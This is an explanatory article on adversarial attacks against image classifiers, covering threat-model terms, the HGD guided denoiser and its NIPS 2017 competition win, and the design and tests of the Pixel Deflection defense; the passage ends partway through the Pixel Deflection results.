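# White-box breaks of image-classifier defenses tested only against black-box or transfer attacks

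## What do white-box, black-box and transfer robustness mean?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "tabby cat" or "stop sign". An attacker can make many classifiers return a wrong label by making very small changes to the picture's pixels, often too small for a person to notice. Researchers have proposed defenses against this for more than a decade. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes a history in which researchers publish defenses they have tested against fairly weak attacks, and others then break those defenses with stronger attacks.

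Two defenses presented at the 2018 computer-vision conference CVPR, the high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) and Pixel Deflection, clean up a picture before passing it to an ordinary classifier. HGD had won the defense track of a competition at the NIPS 2017 machine-learning conference, and both defenses did well in their authors' tests. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, later reduced the accuracy of both to 0%. Whether this refuted the claims made for the defenses depends on which attacker their authors had in mind, and the usual terms for attackers, "white-box" and "black-box", have more than one meaning.

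### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Write $x$ for the original image, $y$ for its true label and $m(x)$ for the classifier's answer. An adversarial example $x'$ then satisfies two conditions:

$$m(x') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every pixel value } i.$$

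The perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel. Image files usually store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets each value move up or down by as many as four steps. Athalye and Carlini used 4/255. The organizers of the NIPS 2017 competition chose budgets at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 out of 255 (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, 2018). Some researchers instead limit the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, which caps the total change but lets a few pixels change a lot. Such a budget does not convert directly into a value of $\varepsilon$.

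An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack is harder because it has to produce one particular wrong label.

Robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that the classifier still labels correctly, always for a stated attack and budget. It can change greatly with the choice of attack. In the competition, Kurakin and colleagues ranked each defense by its average score over all the submitted attacks, and afterwards also computed its score against the attack that hurt it most. Their best baseline defense averaged 77.3% but scored only 1.9% against its worst attack. Even 1.9% is an upper bound, because a better attack might reduce the accuracy further.

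Undefended classifiers also start from different accuracies on clean images, depending on which images are counted. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (the HGD paper), counted all their test images, so their classifier started at 76.7%. Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, excluded the images that the classifier got wrong before any attack, so their classifier started at 100%.

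### How gradient attacks work

Most attacks rely on the loss, a number $J(m(x), y)$ that grows as the classifier gives the true label less probability. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it. Both use the gradient, a list of slopes, to choose their adjustments. The attacker's gradient has one slope per pixel value, which measures how the loss would change if that value increased slightly.

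Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest such attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(m(x), y)\big).$$

The attacker computes the gradient once and keeps only the sign of each slope. The attacker then moves every pixel value by the full budget, up where the slope is positive and down where it is negative.

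Small changes to pixel values can greatly alter a classifier's output because an image has many values and the effects add up. Suppose a classifier's score were a weighted sum of pixel values between 0 and 1. A color image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values. If every weight has size 0.001, an FGSM step of 4/255 shifts the score by $268{,}203 \times 0.001 \times 4/255$, or about 4.2. Random noise of the same size per pixel mostly cancels out and would typically shift the score by less than 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

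FGSM is cheap, but it trusts a slope measured at one point across the whole step. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the version of the attack that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, takes many smaller steps and measures the slope again each time:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(m(x^{(k)}), y)\big)\Big).$$

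The attacker starts from a random point within the budget. In each round, the attacker takes a step of size $\alpha$, usually well below $\varepsilon$, in the direction given by the sign of the current gradient. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then moves any pixel value that differs from the original by more than $\varepsilon$ back to that limit. Kurakin and colleagues point out that, apart from the random start, this is the same procedure as an earlier attack, iterative FGSM.

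Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The losses it reached were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers, so they conjectured that other gradient attacks would not find inputs with much higher loss. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls PGD the standard benchmark attack. But PGD looks for inputs that raise the loss of whatever function the attacker gives it. If the deployed system computes a different function, even a thorough search may find few inputs that fool the system.

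### Defenses that change the image first

A preprocessing defense creates that difference. It applies a transformation $t$ to the image and then runs an ordinary classifier $m$ on the result, so the whole system computes $m(t(x))$. In HGD, $t$ is a neural network trained to estimate the adversarial noise and subtract it. In Pixel Deflection, $t$ replaces some randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the result. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tried JPEG compression and several other transformations as $t$. These defenses are appealing partly because the defender can leave an existing classifier unchanged. However, $t$ must hardly alter clean images, or accuracy drops even without an attack.

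An end-to-end attack treats $t$ and $m$ as one model. By the chain rule, its gradient has two factors:

$$\nabla_x J(m(t(x)), y) = \left(\frac{\partial t}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_z J(m(z), y)\Big|_{z = t(x)}.$$

The right-hand factor is the slope of the classifier's loss at the transformed image. The left-hand factor uses the derivative of $t$ to convert that slope into one for the pixels the attacker controls. Someone who attacks $m$ alone uses $\nabla_x J(m(x), y)$, which lacks the left-hand factor and measures the slope at the untransformed image. If $t$ contains a step with no usable derivative, as Pixel Deflection's does, an end-to-end attacker has to approximate the left-hand factor.

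### What the attacker knows

An attacker needs the network's weights to compute either gradient, so a claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, may do and wants. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguished three levels of knowledge. They were studying detectors, which are programs that flag manipulated images, but their definitions also apply if $t$ replaces the detector. Kurakin and colleagues also used three levels but divided them differently. Together, the two schemes give four kinds of attacker.

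| Attacker | What the attacker has | Carlini and Wagner | Kurakin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the defense | Often the weights of $m$; nothing about $t$ | Zero-knowledge | No separate name |
| Aware, without parameters or queries | The type of defense and how the defender trained it | Limited-knowledge | Black box without probing |
| Aware, with queries | The same, plus the system's answers to chosen inputs | No separate name | Black box with probing |
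| Full knowledge | The design and weights of both $m$ and $t$ | Perfect-knowledge | White box |

The match is inexact in places. "Black box without probing" covers an attacker with limited knowledge or none, and Kurakin and colleagues do not separately consider whether that attacker knows about the defense. Athalye and Carlini hold that even a black-box attacker may know that a defense is in place, and that only its exact parameters are secret. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) uses "black-box" for an attacker who is completely unaware of any defense. A less ambiguous name for this is an oblivious attack. Its opposite is an adaptive attack, which is designed with the particular defense in mind.

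In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a white-box attacker facing a randomized defense knows the distribution from which the defense draws its random numbers but cannot see the numbers drawn. This applies to Pixel Deflection, which picks new pixels each time it runs.

The four rows are also not strictly ordered by how much the attacker knows. An attacker who has never heard of $t$ can have the exact weights of $m$, which an attacker who knows about $t$ may lack. When the classifier and detector were separate models, Carlini and Wagner gave the limited-knowledge attacker access to the classifier because they wanted to measure how much security the detector added.

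Authors use "gray-box" for several different positions on this scale, although the term suggests the middle. Guo and colleagues use it for an attacker who has the classifier's design and weights but doesn't know about the defense (the top row). In *MagNet* (2017), which introduced the defense of that name, the gray-box attacker knows everything about the defense except its parameters (the second row). Li, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Online Alternate Generator against Adversarial Attacks*, collected three incompatible definitions from earlier papers and adopted Guo's. "Black-box" is also used inconsistently, though less so, because papers on black-box attacks assume different things about the attacker's knowledge, as Suya (2023) complains in *SoK*. Neither term is much use unless the author also lists what the attacker has access to.

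### Attacks by way of another model

An attacker without the weights cannot compute the target's gradient. Instead, the attacker usually finds or trains another model for the same task, called a surrogate, and runs FGSM or PGD on it. The attacker then submits the resulting images to the target. This is called a transfer attack, and it works because images that fool one model often fool others.

According to Kurakin and colleagues, anywhere from a few percent to almost 100% of adversarial examples transfer from one model to another, depending on the two models and the data. Liao and colleagues tested the widely used network Inception v3 without any defense. At a budget of 4/255, its accuracy fell from 76.7% to 14.5% on images they made using Inception v3 itself, alone or together with other networks, but only to 61.2% on images they made using its successor, Inception v4. The accuracy was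 higher in the second case entirely because the attack didn't use Inception v3's weights.

One explanation for transfer is that models trained on the same task learn similar boundaries between classes, so a change that moves an image across one model's boundary tends to move it across the other's. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports measurements that support this. Transfer is common but not guaranteed, and the paper also describes an altered set of handwritten digits on which adversarial examples fail to transfer between linear and quadratic models.

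Attackers can improve their odds by attacking several surrogates at once, on the theory that an image that fools all of them is more likely to fool the target. They can also make the surrogate resemble the target. Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge attacker trains a surrogate in the same way as the target, on separate data of similar size and quality. If that attacker knows about a preprocessing defense, the surrogate can also include the attacker's own copy of $t$, which an oblivious attacker would have no reason to add.

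Attackers can do better if they can query the target. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), the attackers sent 800 queries each to Amazon's and Google's commercial classification systems, trained surrogates on the answers and used them to craft adversarial examples. Amazon's system misclassified 96.19% of the examples and Google's 88.94%. A query attack can also work without a surrogate, by making small changes to the input and using the system's answers to choose the next change. According to NIST, recent attacks of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

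### Two attackers, both "white-box"

A made-up example with two pixels shows how much the attacker's knowledge of $t$ can matter. The pixel values are $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $m$ outputs "cat" whenever the score $3x_1 - 2x_2 - 98$ is above zero. The transformation $t$ replaces both pixels with their average. The picture (100, 100) has the true label "cat". Its score is 2, and $t$ leaves it unchanged. The budget is 4/255.

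The first attacker has the weights of $m$ but does not know about $t$. To lower the score, this attacker subtracts 4 from the first pixel and adds 4 to the second, which gives (96, 104) and a score of −18. On its own, $m$ now misclassifies the image by a wide margin. But in the defended system, $t$ averages the pixels back to (100, 100), and the answer is "cat" again.

The second attacker also knows $t$. After averaging, the score is the mean of the two pixels minus 98, so this attacker darkens both. The resulting picture, (96, 96), has a score of −2 with or without $t$, and the defended system misclassifies it. Measured on the original picture alone, robust accuracy at 4/255 is 100% against the first attacker and 0% against the second.

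Both attackers had full access to a model's weights, and either could describe the attack as white-box. Yet the first attacker made an adversarial example on one function, $m(x)$, and submitted it to another, $m(t(x))$. That is a transfer attack, with the bare classifier as the surrogate. The surrogate happens to be a component of the target, which makes it an unusually close match, but $t$ still stands between them. (The numbers here are rigged so that averaging cancels the first perturbation exactly. A real denoiser may remove only part of it.)

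Published papers also differ on whether a white-box attacker knows about the defense. *Adversarial Defense via Image Denoising with Chaotic Encryption* (2022) reports that the denoiser HGD originally defended against images made with the gradient of the classifier alone, whereas Athalye and Carlini used the gradient of the denoiser and classifier together. NIST's current definition of a white-box attack includes knowledge of any defense, which agrees with Athalye and Carlini.

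Liao and colleagues called an attack white-box when the model used to make it was, or included, the classifier they were protecting. They concede in a footnote that in Carlini and Wagner's terms such attacks "should be called oblivious attacks". Prakash and colleagues likewise introduced white-box attackers as people who can see the classification model's weights. In a later table comparing their defense with others, they describe attacks made without awareness of the defense as "Black-box". They thus use both terms for someone who attacks $m$ and ignores $t$.

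## How did the guided denoiser win the 2017 competition, and what did its authors claim?

Six researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing built the guided denoiser (HGD) and entered it in the NIPS 2017 competition, where it finished first of 107 defenses. They published the method that December, along with their own tests. The denoiser in those tests differed slightly from the competition entry and faced different attacks, so a good result in one does not guarantee a good result in the other.

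### Predicting the noise

HGD's denoiser estimates the noise in an attacked image and subtracts it:

$$t(x') = x' - n(x').$$

Here $x'$ is the attacked image, $n(x')$ is the network's estimate of the noise, and $t$ is the whole denoiser. Liao and colleagues had the network predict only the noise because they considered that easier than reconstructing the full image.

For $n$ they used a U-net, a type of network also used to outline structures in medical images. The image passes down through five blocks of layers, four of which halve its width and height, and then up through four blocks that enlarge it. On the way down, the network takes in increasingly large regions of the picture but loses fine detail, so shortcuts carry the output of the early blocks across to the later blocks that work at the same resolution. The classifier's accuracy on clean images was 76.7% with no denoiser, 75.3% with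 the U-net, and 58.3% with a version of the denoiser that had no shortcuts.

The obvious way to train such a network is to compare pixels. The loss is then the total absolute difference between the denoised image and the clean original:

$$L_{\text{pixel}} = |t(x') - x|.$$

The authors first trained a denoiser this way (the "pixel-level denoiser" from here on). It removed noise, but closeness to the originals in pixels was a poor guide to whether the classifier would recover. On images made using the classifier's own gradients at a budget of 16/255, the denoiser cut the average pixel distance from the originals by more than 60%, yet the classifier got only 13.8% of the denoised images right, compared with 14.4% without a denoiser. At 4/255, the denoiser raised accuracy only from 14.5% to 20.0%. The version without shortcuts raised it to 51.4%, even though it left those images farther from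 the originals than the attack had.

### Error amplification

To find out why, Liao and colleagues followed the leftover noise through the classifier. Write $f_l(x)$ for the list of numbers that the classifier computes at layer $l$ when given the clean image $x$. For an altered image $x_p$, they measured the relative disturbance at each layer:

$$E_l = \frac{|f_l(x_p) - f_l(x)|}{|f_l(x)|}.$$

They averaged the disturbance at each layer over 30 images from an iterative attack at 16/255. After pixel-level denoising, the disturbance was small at first but grew from layer to layer. By the top of the network, it was nearly as large as without denoising and far larger than the disturbance from random noise. They call this the error amplification effect.

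The comparison with random noise suggests an explanation. If a denoiser shrinks the adversarial changes without altering their pattern, their effects can still add up.

### A loss measured inside the classifier

HGD keeps the U-net and changes what its training rewards. Instead of comparing pixels, the loss compares what the classifier computes from the two images:

$$L = |f_l(t(x')) - f_l(x)|.$$

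In each round of training, the attacked image goes through the denoiser and then through the classifier as far as layer $l$. The clean original goes through the classifier to the same layer, without the denoiser. Training adjusts the denoiser's weights to reduce the sum of the differences between the two results, and leaves the classifier's weights fixed. The method gets its name because the classifier "guides" the denoiser.

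Liao and colleagues tried three versions. The feature-guided denoiser takes $l$ to be the topmost convolutional layer, which holds a detailed summary of the image's content. The logits-guided denoiser uses the logits, the class scores before conversion to probabilities. Neither needs the image's true label, since the target is whatever the classifier computed from the clean image. The class-label-guided denoiser needs the true label because it uses the classifier's ordinary loss instead of that comparison. The three performed similarly. The team made the logits-guided version their default but used the feature-guided one in their competition entry.

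With the new loss, the disturbance at the top of the classifier fell to about the level that random noise causes. But the logits-guided denoiser left images farther from the originals, pixel by pixel, than the attack had. When the authors plotted its predicted noise against the actual noise, the predictions were scattered and on average too large, whereas the pixel-level denoiser's were too small.

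To check whether this was the whole difference, they doubled the pixel-level denoiser's correction. That raised its accuracy at 4/255 from 20.0% to 40.7%, still far below the logits-guided version's 75.2%. So the logits-guided denoiser's corrections were also better aimed. It is best described as having learned to change the image in a way that pushes this classifier back toward its original answer.

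Training the denoiser requires passing gradients backward through the classifier and into the U-net. An end-to-end attacker can do nearly the same, passing them all the way back to the input pixels, because every step in HGD has a usable derivative.

### The authors' own tests

To train the denoiser, Liao and colleagues took 30,000 photographs, 30 from each of the 1,000 classes in the standard ImageNet collection, and attacked each one in seven ways, producing 210,000 training images. They ran the one-step attack FGSM on three networks separately (Inception v3, Inception-ResNet v2 and a 50-layer ResNet) and on all three together. They also ran iterative FGSM on the three together, with two, four and eight steps. For each image they drew the budget at random from the whole numbers 1 to 16, out of 255.

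For testing, they used 10,000 other photographs to make two sets of 40,000 attacked images, each with half the perturbations at 4/255 and half at 16/255. They made the set they called "white-box" using one-step FGSM on Inception v3, the defended classifier, and four-step FGSM on the three training networks together. For the black-box set, they applied the same two methods to Inception v4, which they had not used in training.

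The authors never passed a gradient through the denoiser to make either set, so both consist of transferred images, and even the "white-box" set is an oblivious attack.

| Defense of Inception v3 | Clean images | "White-box" set, 4/255 | "White-box" set, 16/255 | Black-box set, 4/255 | Black-box set, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| Pixel-level denoiser | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
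| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |
| Logits-guided denoiser | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |

Ensemble adversarial training, the strongest rival at the time, retrains the classifier on adversarial examples that come partly from other networks. The logits-guided denoiser beat it in every column of results on attacked images, by 11.2 points on the "white-box" set at 16/255. At 4/255, the denoiser's accuracy was only about one point below its accuracy on clean images. It also needed less training, with fewer than 30 passes through its training images compared with about 200 for ensemble adversarial training.

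These are large gains, but each average in the table covers two attacks of unequal strength, which Liao and colleagues list separately in the supplement to the conference paper. At 16/255 on the "white-box" set, the logits-guided denoiser scored 74.2% against the one-step attack and 64.1% against the four-step attack. The supplement also has a harder black-box test, for which they attacked five networks at once. At 16/255 in this test, the denoiser led ensemble adversarial training by about 20 points against one-step attacks, but against eight-step FGSM, the strongest attack they tried, it scored 59.4% and ensemble adversarial training 59.3%. Liao and colleagues describe the denoiser as ahead "by a large margin" in this test, which is fair for the one-step attacks but not for the strongest one.

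The choice of attacks also favored the denoiser. Its training images included examples from both attacks in the "white-box" set. The black-box set used a new network but no new method, so every test image came from FGSM or a short iterative version of it. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the denoiser's ability depends on how representative its training attacks are. They suggest adding other kinds, such as images from a neural network trained to produce adversarial examples directly.

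The authors' evidence that HGD generalizes comes from tests on new classes and a different classifier. When they trained the denoiser on 750 classes and tested it on the other 250, it scored 73.9% on the "white-box" set at 4/255, almost as high as before. A denoiser trained with Inception v3 also protected a ResNet nearly as well as one trained for the ResNet, scoring 71.7% against 72.9% on the "white-box" set at 16/255. What the denoiser learned was therefore not tied to particular objects or entirely to one classifier, but neither experiment included an attacker who changed tactics.

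The authors also called two tests in the supplement white-box, although the attack took the whole defense into account only in the first. They made a new set of images using the gradients of the adversarially trained network, which has no preprocessing step, so its weights are the entire defense. The network's accuracy on those images was 71.4% at 4/255 and 61.7% at 16/255. The authors then put a denoiser in front of the same network and reused the same images, which had been made without the denoiser's gradients. Accuracy rose to 75.0% and 72.5%.

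### How the competition worked

The competition tested HGD against attacks that its authors had not chosen. Google Brain organized the competition, and the data-science platform Kaggle hosted it. Final entries were due on October 1, 2017. Teams could submit programs in three tracks, and the final round had 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defenses.

The organizers gave participants 1,000 images for development and kept another 5,000 secret for the final. All were new photographs, so nobody could have tuned a program to them in advance. Kurakin and colleagues report that the organizers split the secret images into batches of 100 and drew a budget for each batch. Each attack program received the images and the budget and returned altered images. If a pixel had changed by more than the budget allowed, the organizers moved it back to the limit. They then ran every defense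 on every altered image. A program that took more than 500 seconds on a batch lost the rest of that batch.

In *CAAD 2018*, Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018) report on a successor competition with nearly the same rules. They state that the budget could be any whole number from 4 to 16, though the organizers used only four of these values in the final.

The time limit constrained the attackers more than it constrained HGD, which needed a median of 51 seconds per batch. The Tsinghua team, which also won both attack tracks, took 423 seconds to run ten steps of an iterative attack against eight networks at once. An attacker outside a competition could run far more steps.

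The attack programs were not given the defenses they would face and could not query them, so by the organizers' definitions this was a black-box contest without probing. But part of HGD's entry was public. The entry averaged the logits of four classifiers, each with its own feature-guided denoiser. Two of the four were adversarially trained networks whose weights anyone could download, and the Tsinghua team's own winning attack used both as surrogates. Under the HGD paper's definition, however, that attack would count as white-box for those two classifiers.

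Another contestant, Yerkebulan Berdibekov, used the term "white-box" more carefully. His fourth-placed defense smoothed images before classifying them, and he had also tested it on images made with the classifiers' own gradients. In his part of the organizers' report, he wrote that this was "not exactly a white-box attack", because the attacked model lacked the smoothing step.

For the competition, the Tsinghua team trained its denoisers on harder images than in the paper. Liao and colleagues list 14 kinds: clean images, images with random noise, and images from 12 attacks, most of them iterative and aimed at seven or eight networks at once. All but the clean images were altered at 16/255. According to Sharma and colleagues, most participants attacked in much the same way, using iterative gradient methods against an ensemble. This similarity probably helped HGD win, though nobody has tested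 how much.

### A high average and a low minimum

A defense earned one point for each altered image it classified correctly. Its final score was the share of all possible points:

$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{1}{|A|\,N}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[d(a(I_k)) = y_k\big].$$

Here $A$ is the set of attacks that processed every image, $N$ is 5,000, $I_k$ is an image with true label $y_k$, and the bracket equals 1 if the defense $d$ classifies the image correctly and 0 otherwise. The table below also gives each defense's worst score, which is its lowest accuracy against any single attack.

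| Rank | Team | Average over attacks | Worst single attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL (HGD) | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |

HGD won with a score of 0.953, nearly 0.03 ahead of the next entry. But it classified only 592 of the 5,000 images correctly against one of the attacks, for a worst score of 0.118. The 24th-placed entry would have won if the contest had ranked defenses by their worst score, which for that entry was 0.536.

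A result this bad can have little effect on the average. HGD's raw total of 691,044 points and its score of 0.953164 imply that 145 attacks counted, so failing completely against one of them would lower a defense's score by less than 0.7 of a percentage point. HGD made 33,956 mistakes, and 4,408 of them, about 13%, came from its worst attack. Without that attack, its average would rise only to 95.9%.

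Many of the other attacks were weak. The organizers' baseline, plain FGSM, ranked 44th in the non-targeted track, so roughly half of the 91 entries did worse than a one-step method from 2014. The photographs were also easy to classify. The organizers had labeled them with existing classifiers and checked the labels by hand, and Sharma and colleagues later measured an error rate of 1.7% for HGD's entry on the clean development images. The 95.3% accuracy from the competition is therefore not comparable with the 75.2% from the authors' own tests, where the classifier's accuracy on clean images was 76.7%.

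Which score matters depends on the attacker. An attacker who cannot query the defense has no direct way to find out which of 145 attacks would work best on it, so an average over plausible attacks is informative, though it should give careless entries less weight than good ones. An attacker who can try several attacks and keep the best will bring the defense close to its worst score, or lower. Kurakin and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from the gap between the average and worst scores. They wrote that high average accuracy seemed achievable but that an adversary able to find the right examples could still fool a model.

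In their report, the organizers do not name the attack behind the 0.118 or say whether it was targeted. It must have finished every batch in time, and the organizers kept its changes within the budget. It ran under the same rules as the other attacks, with no access to HGD's denoisers and no queries.

The attack responsible for the 0.118 remains unidentified, but the published record contains one lead. The Japanese company Preferred Networks entered the fourth-placed non-targeted attack, a neural network trained in advance on 128 graphics processors to turn clean images into adversarial ones in a single pass. In a blog post, the company reports that another participant's analysis, similar to Google's PageRank, ranked its attack first, and it infers that the attack was "especially effective against top defense teams". The post does not include the attack's score against HGD.

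### What the authors claimed

Liao and colleagues claimed that HGD was robust against white-box as well as black-box attacks. In their abstract, they state that it makes the classifier "more robust to either white-box or black-box adversarial attacks" than ensemble adversarial training does, and they repeat the comparison in the introduction. In the conclusion, they drop the comparison and describe the method as "very robust against both white-box and black-box attacks".

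The paper uses "white-box" for attacks on the classifier without the denoiser, and in that sense the white-box half of the comparison matches its results. But most readers would take the term to mean that the attacker knows the whole defense, and the authors never tested such an attacker.

They knew about the difference and conceded in a footnote that Carlini and Wagner would call these attacks oblivious. The footnote was already in the December 2017 version, so it predates the end-to-end break that Athalye and Carlini published the following year. But it is attached to the description of the test sets, and the abstract and conclusion don't mention the qualification.

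This is a substantial concession, because Carlini and Wagner rank the attacker who doesn't know about the defense as the weakest of their three, and write of detectors that any defense "should trivially be able to detect this attack". They treat it as a first test. A defense that fails it will also fail the harder ones, but passing it doesn't show whether the defense can withstand an attacker who knows about it.

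The authors also argued that white-box attacks are less likely in real systems, so defense against black-box attacks "has more practical meaning". In the conference version they called such defenses "more desirable". They gave their black-box claim priority without withdrawing the white-box one.

Kurakin and colleagues, who include all six HGD authors, make a narrower claim in the competition report. They write that defenses of this type fail in the white-box case, "where the attacker is aware of the defense", but that HGD's win shows they can be effective in practice in the black-box case. Sharma and colleagues are more cautious still and credit HGD with black-box robustness to "existing transfer attacks".

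The Tsinghua team, TSAIL, published the code for its winning entry as *Guided-Denoise*, with a link to the trained weights, so anyone could download the denoisers and compute gradients through them.

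## How did Pixel Deflection work, and which attackers was it tested against?

Researchers at Brandeis University designed Pixel Deflection to prevent attackers from passing gradients directly through it, which they can do with HGD's denoiser.

### Moving pixels around

The basic procedure takes only a few lines of code. It picks a pixel $p$ at random from the image $I$, picks a second pixel $n$ at random from a square around the first, and copies the second pixel's value over the first:

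$$I'[p] = I[n], \qquad p \sim \text{Uniform}(I), \quad n \sim \text{Uniform}(R_p^r).$$

Here $R_p^r$ is the square centered on $p$ that reaches $r$ pixels in each direction. Prakash and colleagues call each replacement a deflection. In their main experiments they set $r$ to 10 and made 100 deflections, which alters about 0.1% of the pixels.

The noise that Pixel Deflection adds is meant to resemble the noise already present in natural photographs, and copying a nearby pixel's value worked better than computing a new one. Averaged over six attacks, the complete defense restored 87.5% of labels when each deflected pixel took the value of a random neighbor, but only 72.3% when it took the mean value of the surrounding square.

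The full version also favors pixels outside the main object. It uses a map $\widehat{M}$ that gives every position a value from 0 to 1, high where the classifier detects evidence of an object. After picking a pixel, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and deflects the pixel only if the number is greater than the map's value there. A picked pixel in a patch of sky with a value of 0.1 is therefore deflected 90% of the time, and one in the middle of an airplane with a value of 0.9 only 10%.

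The map has to come from the image under attack, which causes a difficulty. A standard class activation map, $M_c$, shows which regions contributed to the classifier's score for class $c$. Normally $c$ would be the classifier's top answer, but after a successful attack the top answer is wrong, and its map may highlight the wrong region. Prakash and colleagues noticed that attacks tend to leave the other high-ranking classes in place. In 38% of cases, the wrong answer had been the classifier's second choice for the clean image, often a close relative such as the other species of elephant. So they combined the maps of the top five classes, halving the weight at each rank:

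$$\widehat{M}(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \frac{M_{c_i}(x,y)}{2^i}.$$

Pixel Deflection then divided the result by its largest value to get the robust activation map. The attacker's class still got just over half of the total weight, so the averaging reduced the attacker's influence on the map without removing it.

### Smoothing with wavelets

Deflection leaves specks in the image. To remove them, the defense applies a wavelet transform, which represents the image as a set of coefficients. Some coefficients describe broad areas, and others describe differences between neighboring areas at various scales. In natural photographs, a few large coefficients carry most of the content, while noise tends to produce many small ones.

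The program first separates brightness from color, computes the coefficients and shrinks each one toward zero by a threshold $T$:

$$Q(c) = \operatorname{sign}(c)\cdot\max(0,\, |c| - T).$$

Soft thresholding with a threshold of 3 changes a coefficient of 2 to 0 and a coefficient of 10 to 7. Hard thresholding would also change the 2 to 0 but would leave the 10 unchanged. With hard thresholding, the classifier recognized only 39.5% of clean images, compared with 98.9% for the soft thresholding that Pixel Deflection used.

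That method, BayesShrink, sets a separate threshold for each group of coefficients:

$$T \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_x}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the assumed noise strength, which the defender sets in advance, and $\sigma_x$ measures how much the image's own coefficients vary within the group. Where the image has strong detail, $\sigma_x$ is large and the threshold is low, so most of the detail survives. The program then reverses the transform and restores the original color format.

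### Why the attack should suffer more than the picture

Prakash and colleagues argued that classifiers concentrate on the object, but most attacks change pixels all over the image, including areas that have little to do with the object. A defense can therefore disturb the background without losing much of what the classifier needs. They decided against blanking out the background entirely because classifiers also use context, and an airplane, for example, is harder to recognize without the sky around it.

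Pixel Deflection's smoothing step was based on the argument that attackers ignore the wavelet statistics of natural images. An attack will therefore tend to push an image away from those statistics, and smoothing can pull it back.

Both arguments describe only what existing attacks did. An attacker who knew about the map could concentrate the changes on the object, where deflections are rare. "Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection" points out a similar weakness in an earlier defense that cropped the image around the object, which an attacker could fool with a perturbation inside the crop. The paper responds that its own method is random and can alter any part of the image. That is true, but where the map value is 0.9, the method leaves a chosen pixel unchanged nine times out of ten.

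Deflection also cannot work by removing the adversarial noise, because it leaves about 99.9% of the pixels untouched and the values it copies carry adversarial noise too. If so few changes restore the right label, the attacked image must already have been close to getting it. The paper's conclusion refers to "the fragility of adversarial attacks", and the results support that description for the attacks tested.

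### The experiments

Prakash and colleagues drew 1,000 random images from ImageNet's validation set and classified them with ResNet-50, the 50-layer network that Liao and colleagues also used. The reported percentages refer only to the 76% it classified correctly, about 760 images, since an attacker has nothing to do if the classifier is already wrong. Prakash and colleagues made adversarial examples with six untargeted attacks from CleverHans, a public software library.

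Two of the six attacks were FGSM and its iterative version. DeepFool treats the classifier as roughly linear and looks for the shortest path across a class boundary. JSMA changes the pixels with the most influence on the output. L-BFGS, one of the oldest attacks, uses a general-purpose optimizer to find a small change that produces a wrong label. The sixth was Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W), which the authors considered one of the strongest.

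The table shows the share of images labeled correctly with no defense, with each half of the defense alone, and with both. Because deflection is random, the paper also reports a majority vote over ten runs of the full defense on each image.

| Attack | No defense | Smoothing alone | Deflection alone | Both, one run | Both, vote of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 100% | 98.7% | 97.4% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
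| FGSM | 20.0% | 40.6% | 79.7% | 79.9% | 81.5% |
| Iterative FGSM | 14.1% | 31.2% | 82.4% | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| DeepFool | 26.3% | 61.1% | 86.3% | 86.3% | 90.3% |
| JSMA | 25.5% | 89.1% | 95.7% | 91.5% | 97.0% |
| L-BFGS | 12.1% | 67.2% | 90.3% | 88.0% | 91.6% |
| C&W | 4.8% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 92.7% | 98.0% |

(The figures for deflection alone probably also come from a vote, because the authors list them beside the voted results for the full defense.)

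The last row shows the best-known result. C&W reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 4.8%, and the defense raised it to 98.0%. That 98.0% would be about 74.5% if it covered all 1,000 images, as Liao and colleagues' results cover all of theirs, assuming that the defense corrected none of the classifier's original mistakes.

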